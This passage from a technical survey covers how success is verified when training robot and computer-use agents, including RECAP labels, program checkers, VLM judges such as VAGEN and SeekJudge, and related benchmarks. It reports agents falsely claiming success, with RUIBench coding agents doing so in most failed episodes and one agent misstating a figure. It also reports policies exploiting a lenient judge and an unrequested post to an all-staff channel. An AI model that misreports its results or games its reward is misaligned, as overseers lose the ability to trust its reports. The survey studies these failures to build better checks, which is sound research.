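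A physical robot then learned to put a lid on a pot, using a prompt tuned on ten demonstrations. It succeeded about as often as with the true reward, which checked the gripper's position. After around 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original prompt.

During this training, however, only the VLM's output determines what counts as success. The labelled failures are all unfinished parts of successful demonstrations. None shows the robot completing the task with the wrong object, so nothing in the search favors an instruction that rejects such attempts.

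### π∗0.6: people label the robot's own attempts

Labels on the robot's own attempts can cover those mistakes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used them to train a VLA at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, has people judge whether each attempt succeeded, and turns that one label into a reward for every step:

- 0 at the last step of a success;
- a large negative number at the last step of a failure;
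- −1 at every other step.

A value network, initialized from a small VLM, takes the camera images and the instruction and learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards. This sum is minus the number of steps left if the attempt is on course to succeed, and much lower if it is on course to fail. The network resembles a progress model trained on elapsed time, but the failed attempts in its training data have low targets throughout, so it has to learn to tell them from successes.

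RECAP scores the robot's actions by their advantage, which is the sum of the rewards earned over several steps plus the change in the predicted value. WEAVER calculates advantage the same way, but with discounting. Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 100 steps to fold. If it predicts 30 more after the robot has worked for 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot has saved 20 steps. If a fold comes undone and the network instead predicts 90 more, the advantage is −50 − 90 + 100 = −40.

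The policy learns to reproduce both good and bad actions, each labeled in text as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" depending on a threshold set for the task. When the robot works, the label is always positive, to prompt the policy for better actions. People can also correct mistakes by taking over during an attempt, and RECAP labels all their corrections positive. After each round of attempts, both networks train again on all the data collected for the task.

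Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. They compared it with training the same model only on demonstrations of the target task. Adding the robot's own attempts and people's corrections more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate reached about 90% or more on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

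Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections, raised successes per hour by 50% for T-shirts and shorts. Box assembly took 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with corrections. Its successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting rate after the second.

Another experiment tested whether labels could remove a specific mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position from which the original policy often failed to do so. People labelled every attempt that ended with the collar down a failure, even though a shirt folded that way looks almost right. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

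The labels weren't enough by themselves. On the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues used the same data to train PPO and a method that copies actions in proportion to their advantage, and both produced far fewer successes per hour than RECAP. People had to reset the scene as well as label every attempt.

### How many verified outcomes, and when

The four methods need very different amounts of checking:

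| Method | Verified outcomes | When they are needed | What decides success during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-PBRS | One per step, for a million steps | Throughout training | The simulator |
| FuRL | One per step, for a million steps | Throughout training | The simulator |
| Demo2Reward | Every frame of 3 demonstrations (10 on the real robot) | Before training | The VLM |
| RECAP | One per attempt, for 300 to 960 attempts per round | After each round of attempts | People |

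Demo2Reward needs the least work, since a person can label a demonstration by marking when the task is complete. It suits tasks where the judge's main mistake is declaring success too early. If the policy might learn to open the wrong drawer, the labels have to include attempts that do so. Luo and colleagues' 384 labelled episodes included such attempts, and RECAP keeps adding new ones as the policy changes.

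A person can't check for success a million times, as a simulator easily can. Potential-based shaping doesn't need that many checks, because the verified reward can arrive once, at the end of the episode. A person could label each attempt, as in RECAP, while a VLM supplied the potential during the attempt. Müller and Kudenko tested their method only in simulation, so it is unclear whether a few hundred labelled attempts would be enough on a real robot. In software tasks, a program can sometimes check the outcome of every attempt.

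## Judging computer-use agents and probing the software for evidence

A computer-use agent receives an instruction and screenshots, and operates ordinary software by clicking and typing. Its environment is easier to inspect than a robot's because files, settings and database records hold the exact state. A program can read them after each attempt and assign the reward. The usual alternative is to have a VLM judge the screenshots, much as it would judge a video of a robot.

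### How program checks and VLM judges go wrong

OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop application tasks, has a script to check each task. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, tested the scripts in its corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 361 tasks, and people reviewed the scripts' verdicts. They found no failures among the accepted attempts, but two reviewers agreed that 34 of the roughly 160 rejected attempts were successes.

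These were mostly solutions that the script's author had not foreseen. One agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands instead of the menus. Another had to name a photo after the mountain it showed, and the script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" but not "Mount Huashan.jpg". A third added a table column at position D, but the script checked only position C, even though the instruction had not given a position.

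A script can also accept a failure if it checks too little. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, describe an agent in a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr that placed the correct order but sometimes then placed another. A script that checked only for the correct order would count this as a success. Their checking program also reads an audit log, where the extra order should appear.

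Someone has to write and maintain these programs. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeekJudge* that each application needs its own checker, that an update can break the checker, and that stored answers to questions such as who runs a company go out of date. *Veritas* (2026) automatically generates the programs from the task and the starting state, but they still have to anticipate the valid solutions.

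A VLM judge needs no task-specific code and can accept a solution that nobody foresaw. However, it has only the screens that the agent displayed, which may not show the contents of a file or a setting inside a closed menu.

### Checking one task with VAGEN

Cui and colleagues' verifier, VAGEN, can look for the missing evidence. It is a VLM agent that takes over the computer after the attempt and can retrieve earlier screenshots, run shell commands or Python code, and click and type like the original agent. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the actions, then checks earlier screenshots, and interacts with the software only if the outcome is still unclear. The summary leaves out the original agent's plans and reasoning, which may contain mistakes.

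In one OSWorld task, the user wanted the Ubuntu operating system switched to Do Not Disturb. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the toggle, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent then reported success. VAGEN checked the attempt as follows:

1. It called up the screenshot from before the click, which showed the toggle off, and the one from after it, which didn't show the toggle at all.
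2. It took a new screenshot. A software-update notification was still on the screen, which suggested that Do Not Disturb was off.
3. It opened the wrong menu, closed it with the Escape key, and clicked the clock to open the notification panel.
4. The toggle was still off.
5. It ran shell commands to confirm this and returned a verdict of failure, with high confidence.

Someone judging only the recording would have had to guess. But probing has a risk, because a stray click on the toggle would have completed the task and destroyed the evidence. When Cui and colleagues had VAGEN check the same attempt several times, they told it to read without changing anything and used a second model to enforce the rule. They recommend running such verifiers in a sandbox with limited permissions.

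### How much probing helps

This table gives each verifier's accuracy on OSWorld-Verified according to the human-reviewed labels. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model.

| Verifier | Attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attempts by UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot only | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| ProRe, an earlier interactive verifier | 87.3% | 88.4% |
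| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% |

The gain from 84.7% to 92.9% is over the best judge that didn't interact with the software. Against the scripts' own labels, the scores are lower, at 78.1% and 83.1%, because the scripts count some correct verdicts as errors.

Judged against the human-reviewed labels, the scripts themselves were right about 91% of the time, close to VAGEN's accuracy. All of their errors were missed successes, while about 6% of the attempts that VAGEN accepted had failed. That share was 11.5% for the weaker agent's attempts. As in robot training, false positives are usually more harmful than missed successes, so a script may still be the safer reward where one exists.

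Probing is also slow. VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to check an attempt, compared with 6.4 without its three tools for interacting with the computer. Removing the tools also lowered its agreement with the scripts from 83.1% to 78.5%. The ability to click and type mattered most. Removing only that ability reduced agreement to 79.4%, while removing shell commands and Python reduced it to 82.0%.

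Training with VAGEN as the reward raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% for ProRe. The training used 6,000 generated tasks and GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Cui and colleagues did not train a policy with program checks as the reward for comparison.

Probing the software doesn't always show whether an agent completed its task. *VeriCUA* (2026) lets its verifier abstain when the evidence is insufficient, so a training algorithm could leave out that attempt instead of basing its reward on a guess.

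### Writing the criteria before looking at the attempt

A judge needs the right standard as well as good evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks that first writes a rubric from the instruction alone. It does this because an earlier version, which wrote and scored the rubric together, tended to fit the criteria to whatever the agent had done.

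The verifier produces a *process score* and an *outcome*. The process score is the points the agent earned divided by the points available. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login wall can get a full process score and still fail on outcome. For training, the outcome is closer to a verified result, since a policy rewarded on process alone could earn full reward for runs that end at a login wall.

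Small flaws in a rubric can reverse the verdict. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9, or 56%. Without the extra criteria it scored 5 out of 6, or 83%, which is above the 80% threshold for success. The verifier also avoids penalizing the same mistake twice. If the agent picks the wrong member of a band, it loses points for that choice but not for then looking up that person's net worth.

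To handle long attempts, the verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines only the most relevant ones for each. It scores the attempt against the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text and then with the screenshots added, to find claims that don't match the screen. In one case, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement when the page showed 2.8%. Verifying an attempt with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

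### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 attempts by the web agent Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 of them and outside annotators labelled 106. The measure is Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 79% of attempts, and chance alone would give 65.6%, κ is 0.134/0.344, or 0.39. These are the results for outcomes, with the same model, GPT-5.2, behind all three verifiers:

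| Verifier | κ, in-house / outside | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The design clearly helped, since the model was the same. Rosset and colleagues also conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but the evidence for this is weaker. They developed the verifier on the in-house set, and the outside annotators gave the labels in the table after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. Against the labels the annotators gave beforehand, the verifier's κ was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators, and it rejected 62% of the attempts they had called successes.

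Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected real oversights, as when one annotator had passed an agent that found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the study can't separate these cases from real corrections. The verifier accepted few failures under either the original labels (5%) or the revised ones (4%), and this error rate matters most for a reward.

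### SeekJudge's timeline of changes

Wan and colleagues found that extra screenshots can make a judge less accurate. They took 123 attempts whose outcome could be determined from a single screenshot, and always showed the judge that screenshot. As they added others from the same attempt, the judge's F1 score fell from 68 to 61. Adding the same amount of meaningless image noise did not lower the score, so the drop was caused by the competing content in the extra screenshots.

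SeekJudge therefore turns the recording into text first. For each step, it compares the screenshots from before and after the action and writes down what changed. It also identifies which button or field the agent clicked, since the raw action may be only a pair of coordinates. For the Do Not Disturb task, the entry for the failed click might read "clicked the Do Not Disturb toggle; the panel closed and the desktop appeared". SeekJudge then reads all the entries and, for up to eight rounds, picks a screenshot that could resolve an uncertainty and checks one question against it. One fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model does all of this. Unlike VAGEN, SeekJudge can't inspect anything outside the recording.

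At the end it rates the attempt on seven scales, including completion and the strength of the evidence for and against success. A small statistical model turns the ratings into a score S. SeekJudge also puts each of the N steps into one of nine classes, with a value s. Completing part of the task is worth 0.15, for example, and a harmful wrong action −0.15. The reward is

R = S + (2/N) Σ s

Suppose an attempt has S = 0.70 and ten steps, of which two complete part of the task, one is harmful and seven are neutral. It earns 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.73. Because the formula averages the step values, an agent can't earn more just by taking more steps.

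The step judgements are still unreliable. Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, a set of 278 deliberately difficult attempts in which people labelled every executed step. SeekJudge's F1 was 74.2 for judging whole attempts, compared with 82.2 for a human expert, but only 38.0 for identifying which steps were wrong.

### Training on a judge instead of a program

Wan and colleagues also examined cases where a program and a judge disagreed. The judge was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, not SeekJudge, and its verdicts differed from the program's on 71 of about 1,000 attempts. A person reviewed these 71 without knowing which verdict was the judge's and which was the program's, and agreed with the judge in 48 cases and the program in 23. The review did not cover cases where both made the same mistake.

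They then trained two models on three groups of OSWorld tasks, using either the program's verdict or a judge's as the reward. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are earlier VLM judges. The table gives average success on new tasks, which the program measured in every case:

| Reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
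| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

Policies trained on SeekJudge's reward beat those trained on the program's reward by an average of 3.3 percentage points in testing (standard error about 1.2), and did better in five of the six combinations of model and task group. This is surprising because the program also decided the test results. On the training tasks, the program's reward did better, at 56% to 49% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each group had only 12 to 24 training tasks, so policies trained on the program's reward may have overfitted them.

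Only part of SeekJudge's advantage over the program comes from its graded reward. In one of the six combinations, a yes-or-no version of SeekJudge reached 35.9%, compared with 30.4% for the program and 38.8% for the full reward.

The program also contributed to SeekJudge's reward. It labelled about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policies, and the statistical model that produces S learned from them. A version of the model fitted to other benchmarks instead still reached 36.5% in the same combination. Results like these also vary between training runs. Sahu and Pandey estimate that, with as much variation as in their own experiments, a single-run improvement of the size usually published would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

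Judges differ greatly in how easily a policy can exploit them. When Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on CUAJudge's verdicts, the share of attempts that CUAJudge accepted rose by 30.1 points, but the share that the program accepted rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. The program may have rejected some valid solutions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as CUAJudge's.

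### One hidden error in a long recording

Errors are harder to spot in longer tasks. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out both. Swapping the two recordings pairs each instruction with competent work that doesn't match it. In one 115-step recording, the person draws a pentagon where the instruction calls for a triangle, then recolours and exports the design as requested. The benchmark has 1,373 combinations of instruction and recording, 523 of them correct. The median length is 121 steps and the maximum is 358.

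Some judges received the whole recording at once, while others used tools to open screenshots they chose. The results are from the harder of the two test sets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns.

| Judge | Correct recordings accepted | Mismatches rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, whole recording | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
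| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole recording | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Qwen. Their best versions are only about three points apart in balanced accuracy, but Qwen accepts 38.5% of the mismatches and GPT-5.5 accepts 10%, so rewards based on them would differ greatly. These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

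In a separate test, a judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than guessing. Many robot success detectors also rely on the end of an attempt.

Unwanted side effects were the hardest error to identify. GPT-5.5 rejected the recording and named this type of error in 24% of such cases, and no other judge did so in more than 12%. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which the person posted a project update to a channel for the entire staff, which was not part of the instruction. The judges could not open the applications, so the benchmark doesn't show how much probing would help.

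### What carries over to robots

Agents that control robots need independent verification just as much. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots and claimed success at the end of 82% and 71% of their failed episodes, respectively. In one test, telling the agent which of its actions had failed reduced such claims only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed episodes. A task can fail even when every grasp and placement succeeds, so checking individual actions can't replace checking the outcome.

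VAGEN starts with evidence that is easy to gather and moves to evidence that takes more work. This order suits robots well because taking more camera images requires little effort and doesn't disturb the scene. *PROVE* (2026) judges a mobile robot from three cameras and six frames at the end of the attempt, and accepts the attempt only if the images confirm every condition of success. Several views help when the gripper hides an object, and later frames can show whether the object has settled. PROVE sets the conditions before it judges the images, as the Universal Verifier does with its rubric.

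Probing is harder to justify for robots than for software, because a physical check can change the outcome. A program can read a file without changing it, and a virtual machine can return to a saved state. But a robot that pushes a plug to check whether it is fully inserted may push it in, turning a failure into a success. A robot that nudges a stack of blocks may knock it over. The extra movement also takes time in every episode.

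Two recent robot-control systems take precautions against this. *LEAF* instructs the robot to test an assumption with a small, reversible movement, such as lifting an object partway to test the grip, before doing anything it can't easily undo. The test must also obey the rules of the task. After every release, the robot must look again to check that the object has stayed in place. *RoboVerify* favours leaving the last object undisturbed after the robot releases it, and moving the arm back only slightly, if at all.

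During training, a robot could use camera evidence to judge every episode and physically probe only a random sample of the accepted ones. If many of those turned out to be failures, the researchers could correct the judge before training the policy further. Checking with swapped instructions takes even less effort because it needs only existing recordings, as in Luo and colleagues' test of the word "middle".
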